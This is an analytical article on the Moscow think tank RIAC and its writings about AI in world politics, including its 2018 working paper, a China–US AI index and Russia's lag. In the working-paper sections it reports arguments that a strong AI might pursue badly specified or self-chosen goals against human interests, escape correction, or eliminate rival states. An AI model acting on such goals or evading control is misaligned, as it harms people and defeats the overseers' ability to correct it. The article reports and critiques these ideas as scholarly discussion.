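# The Russian International Affairs Council on artificial intelligence and international relations

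## What RIAC is and how it produces its work on AI

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. Most of its work concerns Russia's relations with other countries, regional conflicts and sanctions, but it has also published a working paper, analyses, columns and interviews on how artificial intelligence may affect world politics. Some of this work is in English, which makes RIAC a convenient source for foreign readers interested in Russian thinking on the subject.

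Not everything RIAC publishes is a statement by the Russian government, even though Russia's foreign minister chairs the council's board of trustees. Its authors on AI have included a computer scientist at a German university and the founder of an AI start-up, and the council printed a notice in its 2018 working paper that the opinions were the authors' own.

### Founders, members and money

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the council's creation on 2 February 2010. Its five founders are the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs (RSPP, a big-business lobby) and the news agency Interfax. The council began regular work in July 2011, according to a slide presentation by РСМД (2018), the council's Russian abbreviation. RIAC's *General Information* describes the council as a link between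 the state, scholars, business and civil society.

The council's stated tasks are to give practical recommendations to Russian ministries and agencies that deal with foreign policy, and to present a Russian view of global problems at meetings abroad. These tasks are somewhat at odds, because a ministry benefits most from an adviser who is willing to tell it that it is wrong, while a representative abroad is supposed to argue the country's case. Any given RIAC text on AI may serve either task or both.

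RIAC's highest governing body is the General Meeting of its members. Its annual report for 2018, *Годовой отчет 2018*, lists 160 individual members, including Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov, several deputy ministers and the Kremlin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, as well as newspaper editors, bankers, university rectors and academics. Eleven universities and eleven companies were also members, including Rostec, the state arms and technology conglomerate. Two of the individual members are relevant to the AI work: Andrey Kolosovsky, who handled legal affairs and government relations for Microsoft in Russia, and Anatoly Aleksandrov, the rector of Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Microsoft and Bauman were both involved in the AI events of 2019. A more recent list, RIAC's *Individual Members*, has a similar mixture, including the head of Rossotrudnichestvo, the federal agency for humanitarian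 cooperation abroad, and a vice-president of the Kommersant publishing house.

The board of trustees supervises the council and checks that it keeps to the aims in its charter. RIAC (2015) announced Lavrov's election as the board's chairman after the death of his predecessor, Yevgeny Primakov. In January 2025 the trustees renewed the appointment for four years. On the same day Lavrov (2025) told the members that the council's media and analytical support for the Foreign Ministry's work was in demand. His remark is direct evidence that the ministry finds RIAC useful, but it does not show that the ministry writes or approves what RIAC publishes.

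Officials also sit on the Presidium, the standing body that manages the council. RIAC's *Presidium*, which predates the change of president in 2026, lists five members. Two of them, Peskov and Deputy Foreign Minister Andrey Rudenko, were serving officials.

RIAC had a budget of 130.2 million roubles in 2018, roughly two million dollars at the time. It said the money came from a subsidy, membership fees, commercial work and donations. The budget figure is eight years old and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to the council's finances now. The Foreign Ministry sets the amount of state funding, according to *“Soft power” budget cuts* (2017) by the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank. The institute reported that summer that cuts to state support would fall mainly on RIAC and the Gorchakov Fund, a public-diplomacy foundation, though it did not consider the cuts significant.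 RIAC also works for other state bodies. It organises international expert review for the Russian Science Foundation, according to the foundation's *Contact Information* page.

### Who runs it now

Igor Ivanov, foreign minister from 1998 to 2004, was the council's president when it published its main texts on AI. RIAC (2026) announced that on 31 March 2026 the General Meeting ended Ivanov's term early at his request and elected Dmitry Trenin to succeed him. A Vesti report, *Тренин*, shows that Trenin was still president that September.

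Trenin, the new president, has a background in military affairs and arms control. He served in the Soviet and Russian army and was a member of the delegation at the Geneva talks on nuclear and space weapons, according to RIAC's *Dmitriy Trenin*. He later directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The Endowment ended the affiliation in early 2022, according to its *Dmitri Trenin* page.

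The director general is Ivan Timofeev. Kazakov quotes him under that title in *Глава РСМД* ("Head of RIAC"), a Vesti news item of June 2026. Andrey Kortunov held the job in 2018, when Timofeev was programme director and helped to edit the working paper on AI. The people who handle texts have therefore changed less than the arrival of a new president might suggest.

### How a text comes about

*International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues, December 2018), the council's Working Paper 44, is the best-documented example of how it produces its work on AI. The paper is 60 pages long, in Russian, and covers subjects from the dangers of AI to rivalry between states. The council also held a conference under the same title that year.

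The working paper had five authors:

| Author | Position in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Dmitry Scheftelowitsch | Researcher at TU Dortmund University, specialist in autonomous decision-making systems |
| Maksim Karliuk | Research fellow in law at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development |
| Anton Kolonin | Lecturer at Novosibirsk State University, founder of the Aigents project |
| Sergey Karelov | Founder and chief technology officer of the company Witology |
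| Nikolay Markotkin | RIAC's programme manager for relations with the media and government bodies |

The imprint of the Russian edition, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Karelov, Karliuk and colleagues, 2018), lists Ivanov as chief editor, with seven issuing editors under him. They included Timofeev and Markotkin, the latter also an author of the volume. The imprint does not record who invited the authors, though it was most likely the editors. The authors kept the copyright in their texts, and RIAC claimed it only for the compilation and design. The print run was 350 copies, and the full text is free on the council's website.

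The notice states that the opinions reflect only the authors' personal views and research positions and may differ from RIAC's. It does not specify how far the authors and the council agree, and it does not mention the government.

Much less is on record about RIAC's shorter formats. In 2018 the council was putting ten to fifteen expert commentaries a day on its site, in Russian and English. At that rate, the leadership is unlikely to have weighed each one as a statement of the council's position. Analyses and expert columns normally give the author's name and post. The working paper's editors are public, but for these shorter pieces there is no public record of who proposed the subject, who edited the draft or what was cut. The notice in Working Paper 44 applies to that volume, and although the same understanding probably holds for every column on the site, that is a guess.

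Some of RIAC's analysis begins as work for an outside client. In 2018, for example, the council published teaching materials that came out of a research project for the Eurasian Economic Commission, the executive body of the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. The Commission plainly had an interest in the subject, which readers can take into account. RIAC names no such client on the page for its AI project.

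In an interview, the interviewer chooses the topics and the interviewee is responsible for the answers. A republished article comes from another institution, so RIAC may have done no more than decide to carry it. Official speeches reach the site in the same way. According to RIAC's *General Meeting* page, Lavrov's addresses to the members in 2017 and 2018 were published on the websites of both the Foreign Ministry and RIAC. The council's site carries these speeches by a minister as well as a column by an engineer.

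RIAC's experts also write for Russian newspapers such as *Kommersant* and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. RIAC's *Information for media* requires anyone who reuses the council's material online to give the author's name, the status "RIAC expert" and a link. The label covers outside contributors as well as staff. On the page for Working Paper 44, it appears beside Scheftelowitsch in Dortmund and the entrepreneur Karelov as well as Markotkin, a member of staff. A reader who sees it in a reprint could easily mistake an outside contributor for a spokesperson.

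### The AI project and its events

RIAC's website lists a completed project on artificial intelligence. It shows only six analyses, two expert columns, one comment and one interview from the project. The interview is with Maxim Fedorov, then vice-president for AI and mathematical modelling at Skoltech, a research university in Moscow. Both columns are about malicious use of AI, meaning people's deliberate use of it to do harm, for instance through disinformation or crime.

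The project page also reports on three events from 2019. On 26 June, Bauman University held a workshop called "Sociality and Digitalization: Boundaries of Autonomy". On 11 September, Huayu, a Chinese analytical centre, organised a seminar in Beijing on how new technologies affect international relations. On 29 October, RIAC itself hosted a lecture on AI and human rights by Steve Crown, a vice-president and deputy general counsel of Microsoft, for an audience of Russian specialists. An event like this is even weaker evidence of the council's opinions than a column is, because inviting an outside speaker shows only that RIAC thought the subject worth discussing.

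Still, the events show whom the council could reach before 2022. Its wider network was largely Western but also included Chinese, Turkish and Indian contacts. In 2018 it published jointly with the Royal United Services Institute in London and ran a seminar with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. There is no documentation of which foreign contacts on AI the council kept after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The latest event on the AI project's page is Crown's lecture, which took place more than two years before the invasion, so the page doesn't show whether any of these contacts continued.

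### Terms

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. States disagree on the exact definition, which would determine the weapons a future rule covers. The main forum for discussing LAWS is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts holds these discussions under the treaty.

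Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has a reason to strike first or start an arms race. AI could disturb it if, say, better analysis of sensor data allowed one country to find another's hidden missiles. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them early.

In the opening chapter of Working Paper 44, Scheftelowitsch defines weak AI as an algorithm that solves narrow problems, such as playing chess. Strong AI, a term Scheftelowitsch treats as interchangeable with artificial general intelligence (AGI), is less restricted in its tasks and ideally can do at least what an adult human can, including drawing logical conclusions and planning actions. Scheftelowitsch also warns that the boundary between the two moves. At the start of 2016, by this account, people thought that the board game Go required strong AI, but it became a problem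 for weak AI after the program AlphaGo beat a leading player that March.

The unsigned introduction to the same volume defines strong AI as a system able to make conscious managerial decisions on its own. Unlike Scheftelowitsch's definition, this one requires consciousness and does not require matching an adult across many tasks, so a machine could meet one definition and fail the other. Even within one edited volume, RIAC had no agreed meaning for "strong AI", the term on which most arguments about the long-term danger of AI depend.

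### Deciding whose view it is

A signed column, analysis or chapter is evidence of what its author thinks, even if the author is labelled a "RIAC expert" or works at the council. The exception is an official speaking in office. Lavrov's remarks to the General Meeting, for example, are government statements regardless of which website publishes them.

A text should count as the council's view only if RIAC published it in its own name or one of its governing bodies adopted it. The annual report qualifies because the General Meeting approves it. The closest text on AI is the introduction to Working Paper 44, which has no named author and appeared under the president's editorship. But the notice at the front of the paper also covers the introduction, so it is safer to read it as the editors' framing than as council policy.

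Claims about the Russian government's view need a government source, such as a decree, a ministry statement or a paper that a Russian delegation submits at the UN. A RIAC author who argues the same thing shows agreement, but it would take more evidence to show that the state had asked for the argument, such as a named client or an official who acknowledged the request. As RIAC's founder, supervisor and source of funds, the Foreign Ministry has influence over the institution, which may well affect whom the editors invite and what authors choose to leave out. This influence is very hard to detect in a single article.

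The AI project includes at least one text that an official would not have enjoyed reading. RIAC introduces this analysis with the judgement that Russia cannot hope for global leadership while it lags so far behind in developing and using very large neural networks.

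## The 2018 working paper on the dangers of AI and the race between states

Scheftelowitsch and colleagues wrote Working Paper 44 almost four years before ChatGPT, when the best-known feats of AI were wins at Go and on a television quiz show. Each of the five authors wrote a separate chapter, and the chapters do not form a single argument. Scheftelowitsch and Kolonin ask what a very capable system might do if its goals were wrong. Karelov considers what governments might do to one another to get such a system first. Karliuk and Markotkin write about legal liability and jobs.

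The introduction is unsigned. Its writer dismisses as groundless the press's picture of AI as a Pandora's box that will bring humanity to the brink of an apocalypse, but warns a few lines later that strong AI would call into question the global division of labour, the world order and the architecture of international security. The two statements are consistent if the first is about rebellious machines and the second about rival states, as the writer probably meant. But Scheftelowitsch, Kolonin and Karelov all treat the machine itself as a possible danger, so the reassurance does not fit the volume very well.

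### Machines with the wrong goals

Scheftelowitsch discusses the danger of strong AI in one short paragraph of RIAC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of the chapter. He reports that researchers mainly fear that people will give a badly specified goal to a strong AI with a lot of computing power and material resources, and that the AI will pursue it without regard for human interests. To take an invented example, a system whose only task was to keep a power grid stable might cut off a city's electricity to do so. Scheftelowitsch refers readers to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for possible solutions but does not describe them.

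Scheftelowitsch also declines to say when strong AI will arrive, because it depends on several engineering and mathematical problems of unknown difficulty. He compares it to Fermat's last theorem, which fits on one line but took mathematicians some 350 years to prove. Nobody could have told from the statement how long the proof would take. This is a good argument against confident dates, near or far, since a problem of unknown difficulty may also turn out to be easier than people thought, as Go did in 2016. He is less careful about the future of mathematics elsewhere in the chapter, where he writes that computers had no way of proving mathematical statements that was much better than trying every possible chain of logic. That may hold in theory for the hardest cases, but it was a poor guide to what AI would soon do in practice.

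Kolonin's chapter, which shares its main English title with RIAC's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists six threats. Three are military: autonomous weapons, such as assassin drones that someone could make with a 3D printer; an enemy state that acquires weapons with more capable AI; and the arms race that follows. Two are social. Automation could let a small minority control production while most people lose any part in it, and global networks that process data and make decisions on their own could affect societies in unpredictable ways. Kolonin's example of such networks is China's social credit system. The sixth threat is a system, perhaps industrial or household, that consciously sets its own goals.

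Such goals could conflict with people's, and the system would be well placed to achieve them because it would work faster, process more information and predict events better than people. Kolonin adds that "the community" ("humanity" in the English translation) has not fully studied or recognised the scale of this threat. He does not say this about any of the other five threats.

Kolonin and Scheftelowitsch disagree about where the wrong goal comes from. Scheftelowitsch thinks people choose it and could reduce the danger by specifying goals better, whereas Kolonin thinks the system may choose its own. A careful specification at the start might therefore not last. Kolonin does not think a system has to be a strong AI to do this. It needs only enough autonomy to run for a long time without an operator and enough adaptivity to learn things its makers did not put in.

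Kolonin does not explain how a machine would begin to set its own goals. The closest he comes is a list of seven technical problems that engineers must solve before they can build strong AI. One is consciousness, by which he means an internal picture of the world in which a system can try out strategies before acting. He expects this to make AI much more effective and also more dangerous, so progress towards strong AI would bring the threat closer. Even so, he does not oppose the technology. He thinks strong AI is inevitable unless civilisation perishes first, and that in the very long run it would rescue humanity, since only non-biological forms of information could outlive the Solar System.

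Loss of control also requires that people cannot stop or correct the system, and both chapters contain little on this point. Kolonin partly addresses it by writing that users of deep neural networks cannot check a decision before the system carries it out, or work out afterwards how the system reached it.

His civilian remedies follow from this. He wants governments to fund research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can follow, and on how machines form goals. Engineers would then program a system with values in place of rules and control its goals instead of its individual actions. Developers should open their code, and states should agree on rules that let international bodies, national agencies and private individuals audit algorithms independently. (He also wants an international ban on autonomous weapons.)

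Kolonin's two examples of the open approach are Aigents, which he founded, and SingularityNET, where he was an architect. RIAC prints both affiliations with the chapter, but the examples are still not a neutral choice. Open code could also worsen some of the threats he lists. It would let outsiders find faults in a system, but it would also help a hostile state or the maker of a home-built drone. Kolonin does not discuss this trade-off.

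Karliuk, the lawyer among the five, starts from the same unpredictability and asks who should pay for the damage. In the chapter that РСМД printed in Russian, he considers several existing legal categories. If the law treats an AI system like an animal, its owner pays, but those rules assume a pet that normally harms nobody, and criminal law does not allow such analogies. If a robot becomes a legal person, as a company is and as New Zealand's Whanganui River has been since 2017, it could be liable itself. But there is always a human being behind a company's acts, which may not be true of a robot's. Russian law also has rules for sources of heightened danger, such as vehicles, under which the operator pays unless the cause was force majeure or the victim's own intent. Applying these rules to AI would require deciding which systems are dangerous enough to count. Karliuk does not choose among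 these options, though he hopes to avoid repeating a seventeenth-century Russian case in which a goat was exiled to Siberia for its actions. He thinks making programmers or users liable might work better than making the machine liable, but could slow innovation.

### Karelov's route from ambition to war

Karelov's chapter, which RIAC titles *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* in English, takes up a third of the volume and is the only one with a theory of how AI changes relations between states. The number of countries with a national AI strategy more than tripled between 2017 and 2018. Karelov studied the twenty or so strategies published by the end of August and found two trends in all of them, AI nationalism and AI nationalisation.

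AI nationalism is a policy that puts a country's own economic and military advantage above open international cooperation. Karelov took the term from a 2018 essay by Ian Hogarth and traces the policy to two causes. One is very high expectations of AI. Politicians and generals hope it will raise efficiency in almost every industry, as electricity did, and bring military breakthroughs comparable to stealth technology. Some hope it will let their side overcome nuclear deterrence by shooting faster than the enemy. Karelov acknowledges that these hopes are extrapolations from what AI could do in 2018. His argument holds even if they are wrong, because governments act on what they expect.

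The other cause is technological entanglement. Companies from rival countries develop technology together, and because it has both civilian and military uses, no state fully controls it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had placed AI research in China and hired Chinese specialists. Chinese investors owned large stakes in promising Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities. A government that expects AI to decide its future and sees the technology reaching its main rival through ordinary business has a motive to cut these ties. Karelov expected restrictions on exports, patents, open publication, mergers, investment and the movement of talent. He named China, the United States, India, Britain and France as the countries that had already begun this process.

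Fear of falling behind then leads to AI nationalisation, Karelov's term for merging the resources and aims of the state and private AI companies. This need not mean state ownership. His model is China's policy of military-civil fusion. He credits it with bringing China almost level with the United States in a few years, and concludes that other countries must copy it.

Karelov knew that companies would resist. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to classify drone images. About 4,000 of the company's 85,000 employees had signed a petition against such work. Karelov doubted that companies could keep refusing under a serious threat, because he believed that any democracy ends where the state declares a high level of danger to national security. He compared the possible result to the *sharashkas*, Stalin-era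 prison laboratories where specialists worked on whatever the authorities ordered.

In this scheme, countries without leading AI would become AI colonies of the United States and China. Karelov includes France, Germany, India and South Korea among them, alongside much poorer states. Under this AI neocolonialism, the colonies would supply data, as earlier colonies supplied gold and silver, and could only hope for financial help in return.

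Meanwhile, the two leaders race each other in AI weapons, and Karelov sees two possible endings. One is a great war, after which people would fight the next war with sticks and stones. The other is that a strong AI emerges from the race and removes both rivals because it does not need them. Karelov considers war much more likely but does not rule out the strong AI. In the Russian text, he compares this AI to the forester in a well-known joke, who gets rid of both warring sides. The English translator left out the forester and changed the great war to "World War III".

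The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. Karelov shows why a government might restrict technology and draw companies closer, but he does not explain why war is the likelier ending or why a strong AI would turn on both sides. He also leaves out less dramatic outcomes, such as that of the Soviet-American nuclear race, which led to arms control treaties and then to the collapse of one competitor, without a war between them. Karelov does argue that AI nationalism and nationalisation would at some point become self-sustaining, even if the technology disappointed. That is a reason to think the race would be hard to stop, but it could continue for a long time without a catastrophe.

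### The AI potential index

The idea of two equal leaders depends on how advanced China's AI was by 2018. Karelov reproduces an index of AI potential from *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 study by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The index has four parts, each the simple average of up to three indicators, which are percentage shares, mostly of a world total.

| Part | Indicators, China / US (%) | China | US |
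|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 (4 / 50); funding for makers of programmable chips, 2017 (7.6 / 42.4) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20 / 5.5) | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1 / 26.2); share in the conferences of the main American AI association, 2015 (20.5 / 48.4) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | AI companies (23 / 42); investment in them, 2012–2016 (6.6 / 43.4); start-up funding, 2017 (48 / 38) | 25.9 | 41.1 |

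China's score for hardware, for instance, is (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8. The average of the four parts gives the final result:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 ≈ 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 ≈ 33

By this measure China had about half the potential of the United States. The result depends heavily on the weights. All four parts count equally, so the number of mobile phone users alone makes up a quarter of the index, while start-up funding makes up only a twelfth. Hardware accounts for about 10 of the 15 points separating the two countries. China leads only in data, and the countries would draw level if data made up almost two thirds of the index and the other three parts shared the rest equally.

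Karelov prefers a finding of rough parity from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress. Using material from hearings in March 2017, the commission compared the two countries in nine technologies with civilian and military uses. It judged the United States to be ahead in four, including biotechnology and cloud computing, and China in two, commercial drones and exascale computing (the fastest class of supercomputer). It judged them roughly level in AI, quantum information science and high-performance computing.

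According to Karelov, the Oxford study was good but civilian, and it missed three things that the security experts had considered. China's long-term weapons strategy gave top priority to AI and unmanned systems. Chinese planners wanted to overtake the American military in "intelligent" weapons by skipping stages of development. They also meant to use AI in *shashoujian*, or "trump card" weapons, which a weaker side uses to strike a stronger enemy's most vulnerable points. One example would be a swarm of small drones that disables an aircraft carrier.

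All three are priorities or plans, so they are a reason to expect China to catch up but poor evidence that it had done so by 2018. Karelov is also inconsistent on this point, because he calls the United States the undisputed technological leader in AI in his passage on entanglement.

### Russia as a "special outsider"

By Karelov's logic Russia should be one more AI colony, but he makes an exception and calls it a "special outsider". He takes the idea from an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. As Karelov reads it, Horowitz considers a scenario where countries outside the lead gain a military advantage from AI, and singles out Russia as potentially able to compete for leadership, as China does. Karelov does not explain the scenario. His own reason for the exception is that Russia tends to respond asymmetrically to stronger rivals and still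 has a considerable scientific inheritance from the Soviet Union. AI might therefore benefit Russia more than its general level of technology would suggest, if combined with hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare or quantum computing. He admits that the question needs a separate study.

Markotkin, who worked for RIAC, is much gloomier about the civilian economy. Many Russians do routine, low-skilled work, and in 2018 their productivity was less than half the American level. Automation also threatened the jobs of millions of clerks and officials. In RIAC's English version, Markotkin argues that the social consequences could be harsher than in the West because trade unions are weak and many people work informally. Russian universities mainly trained engineers to maintain machines, which he considers easier to automate than designing them. He regards a tax on robots and a universal basic income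 as too limited, and calls for reform of technical education and targeted help for vulnerable groups, drawing on Russia's experience of factory closures in single-industry towns. He warns that the country otherwise risks becoming "a kind of reserve for yesterday's technologies".

### The forecasts in 2026

Karelov's prediction of a Chinese-American duopoly has proved fairly accurate. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, places American companies at the forefront and names ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek as the products transforming the world economy. This passing remark in an article about Russia does not measure the gap between the two countries, but it suggests an American lead more than the parity that Karelov saw.

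The prediction that China would win through data looks weaker. Karelov reported that many experts expected China to defeat the United States within ten years at most, by 2028, because it would collect far more data. He wrote, without giving a source, that China already had four times as much. He also relied on Kai-Fu Lee, a former colleague, who held that deep learning was the only fundamental innovation in AI and that everything since was fine-tuning. On that view, the country with the most data had most likely won already. But American companies were still in front in 2026, and the argument had left out computing power, even though the index in Karelov's own chapter showed the United States furthest ahead in hardware. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson counts funds, data and fast computing as building blocks of AI and writes that a government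 that limits access to any of them may slow down its competitors.

He was right about how states would restrict technological globalisation, but he went too far in suggesting that AI might stop it altogether. Aaronson describes governments that control exports of advanced chips, require local content in the AI supply chain or exclude foreign firms from support for high-speed computing. But large cross-border deals continue. Kiselev notes that in 2025 Nebius, a Dutch company set up by the founder of the Russian technology firm Yandex, agreed to supply Microsoft with several billion dollars' worth of computing power. Even Russia's supposedly sovereign AI hardware relies on foreign chips that arrive through the grey market, according to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

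Later assessments of Russia fit the word "outsider" better than "special". Markotkin returned to the subject in the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), which states that Russia has no chance of catching up with the United States and China but could lead in certain areas. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in the Russian journal article *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, treat Russia's significant lag behind the United States, China and the European Union as given. Kiselev regards GigaChat, a Russian chatbot, as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He blames Russia's lag on the war in Ukraine, sanctions and emigration, and more fundamentally on weak property rights and the concentration of power in a small circle.

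This also answers Karelov's hopes for the Soviet inheritance. Kiselev recalls that in 2016 Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Russian audience that their country was good at developing technology but always failed to commercialise it: "You want the milk without the cow." But Kiselev writes mainly about business, and a country with no successful AI companies might still use AI well in electronic warfare, so he doesn't settle Karelov's claim about weapons.

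A concern similar to AI neocolonialism appears in Pantserev's *AI-technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty* (2026), which discusses the technological dependence of Russia and its Eurasian Economic Union partners in language models and data centres. Karelov had imagined colonies that give up their data in exchange for AI, whereas Russia's most visible dependence is on imported chips. It has to buy these through intermediaries because the countries that control the technology do not want to sell to it.

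## Publications since 2019 on power, diplomacy and the risks of AI

After the working paper, RIAC's authors wrote about AI mainly in short signed pieces. Their most frequent worries are that Russia and other countries will depend on technology they do not control, and that people will use AI to do harm. They write very little about loss of control over AI, although three of the working paper's five authors had treated AI itself as a possible danger.

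### Russia's lag and foreign technology

Kolonin, one of those three, judges that Russia "cannot hope to aspire for global leadership". In an analysis from around the end of 2021, Kolonin points to the country's lag in "super-deep" neural networks, which have enormous numbers of parameters, the values a network adjusts as it learns. American companies had long dominated the development of these networks, but Chinese companies had begun to compete, and in November 2021 Alibaba created a network with 10 trillion parameters. Kolonin wants Russia to close the gap using its own software, computing equipment and training data.

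Kolonin also sees a possible way to bypass the leaders in AI. The largest networks are opaque, and governments were starting to restrict opaque AI where people's rights, health or lives are at stake. Existing tools can explain a system's decision after it is made, which may satisfy the law but is too late to prevent a death. Kolonin prefers models that engineers can interpret before using them.

Kolonin's candidates are hybrids of neural networks and formal logic. In one design, a network processes raw sound or video and a logical system makes the decisions. In another, the network and the logical system hold the same knowledge, the network as a kind of intuition and the logical system as explicit reasoning, and each learns from the other. Kolonin believes Russian mathematicians lead in this field. His evidence is a prize that a group from Novosibirsk won at an international conference on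 AGI in 2020. One prize is weak support for a national strategy, and Kolonin, a lecturer at Novosibirsk State University, was not a neutral judge.

Kolonin considered the large models very fast memory devices that could not adapt to new conditions without manual tuning or produce new knowledge. This view poorly predicted what such models would do within a few years. His mistake makes his warning about Russia's lag more serious and his proposed alternative less promising.

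Mironenko writes in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Russian companies began to explore language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. Kiselev notes that Russia's research and development spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. Pomozova and Litvak cite a 2023 Oxford index of governments' readiness for AI that ranked Russia 38th and China 16th. But they add that qualitative studies rate Russian specialists highly, especially in military projects, and they believe Russia can still do enough of its own research to avoid depending on others.

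Maxim Fedorov, the Skoltech vice-president, had a more practical plan than Kolonin's because it started with a customer. In an interview with RIAC's Anastasia Tolstukhina in the summer of 2020, Fedorov said Russia should "overtake without catching up". It should first solve problems of its own, such as managing a huge territory and developing its resource industries, and then sell the solutions abroad. He compared Moscow to San Francisco in the number and quality of its AI projects, but admitted that the regions lacked money and infrastructure. His plan would not free Russia from foreign hardware, since systems for running oil fields also need chips.

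Two later analyses examine who owns the world's AI infrastructure. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, wrote around September 2025 that a few corporations effectively set the rules for the whole sector. Martirosyan reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the global cloud and data storage market, and that Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in the third quarter of 2024. Martirosyan describes three possible futures for international rules, without saying which is most likely: states agree on a common minimum through the UN, they keep different but compatible systems, or they split into separate zones that do little more than exchange information.

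Anton Tamarovich, who heads a laboratory on AI trends at HSE University in Moscow, wrote in spring 2026 about the AI summit held in New Delhi that February. He says the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, but thinks the decisive question is how well a country builds AI into its institutions. Countries that do this late, he thinks, will depend more on outside providers.

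Tamarovich takes India as his example, where the developers of Sarvam AI took an open model from the French company Mistral and trained it further on local-language data. He suggests that this approach may suit most countries, and he says Russia's approach to governing AI already resembles India's in many respects. Adapting an open model is cheaper than competing with Google, and it reduces dependence because nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. But the supplier can stop releasing new models, and the country still needs a supplier of chips.

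### AI as a tool for diplomats

Yaroslav Lissovolik, a RIAC member, considers what AI could do for diplomacy in a comment for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. He probably wrote it in late 2019, and RIAC republished it. He says China was already using AI to work out scenarios for its diplomats. He lists other possible tasks, including monitoring agreements, giving early warning of crises, finding the best negotiating strategy and helping to settle disputes.

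Lissovolik's fullest example is the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which IBM developed around trade talks between Canada and the South American bloc Mercosur. It deals with rules of origin, which determine which country a product counts as coming from, and therefore the duty on it. In a hypothetical case, a car assembled in Brazil from Asian parts might or might not count as Brazilian. The system answers questions about these rules in existing agreements and about the other side's negotiating profile. Lissovolik thinks such help would be especially useful to poorer countries, which often lack qualified trade negotiators.

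In a dispute, each government may suspect that the other's AI favours its owner. Lissovolik argues that if several countries build a system together, with procedures they can all verify, they will worry less about its objectivity. This seems right for a shared task, such as checking whether both sides are keeping to a treaty. Joint development works less well for negotiating strategy, which each side wants to keep secret. The countries must also be able to follow how the system reaches its conclusions, and Kolonin thought nobody could yet do this with large neural networks.

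Some evidence supports the suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Factor in the Transformation of International Relations* (Shtrykova and Fyodorov, 2026), a review of expert writing in the Russian journal *Perspektivy*, describes an American test of several language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. All the models were more likely to recommend forceful action in a crisis to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

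Andrey Kortunov, RIAC's former director general, has suggested a simpler remedy for bias. In a March 2025 article that RIAC republished from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, he proposes linking the leading American and Chinese models so that people can use them together. This may add less variety than he hopes, judging by an exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference that Shtrykova and Fyodorov also describe. In it, 28 experts, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all forecast the results of an imaginary security conference held by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The two models gave broadly similar answers, while the experts suggested a wider range of more specific possibilities.

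Lissovolik warns mainly of a widening gap between rich and poor countries. A country with advanced AI can use it to develop still better technology and to negotiate better trade terms, so its lead grows. The IBM system, for example, might help a poor country most, but it strengthens any country that has it. Lissovolik doubts that advanced economies will share what they know, and therefore wants international bodies such as the UN and the World Bank to develop AI of their own.

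The UN and the World Bank have since made modest use of AI, according to Shtrykova and Fyodorov. The UN mission in Libya consulted up to 1,000 people at a time through an AI platform that worked on phones with slow connections and understood local Arabic dialects. The World Bank developed a model to forecast refugee flows into Uganda. These tools are useful but much narrower than the global system Lissovolik had in mind, which would be built with contributions from many countries.

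### The "Rewiring" report

RIAC also republished Valdai's notice of *"Rewiring": Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*, a report by young Russian and Chinese authors who met in a Valdai programme in 2024–2025. The notice, by Bordachev, Sytnik and colleagues, consists of a foreword and a list of authors. Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University led the team and wrote the introduction, the fifth chapter and the recommendations. Maria Bazlutskaya, Nan Hao, Yury Kolotaev and Marina Krynzhina each wrote a chapter.

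Timofei Bordachev, Valdai's programme director, writes in the foreword that AI affects the power of states, what they decide and how they carry out their decisions. He calls it pervasive but poorly understood because it keeps changing, and says the report does not claim to explain it fully.

Bordachev writes that the report, unlike "virtually all other publications" on the subject, "is not a product of corporate or state propaganda". He runs the programme of the club that published the report and is listed among its authors, so his claim is closer to a publisher's recommendation than to an independent assessment. Taken literally, it would also mean that almost everything else RIAC has published on AI is propaganda, including Kolonin's analysis, although Kolonin flatters neither Russia nor the big technology companies.

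Krynzhina teaches at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, but Nan Hao was a fellow with the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, so their affiliations do not settle the matter. It would help to know who paid for the report and whether anyone outside Valdai reviewed it, but the foreword does not include this information. Bordachev also gives no examples of the propaganda he has in mind.

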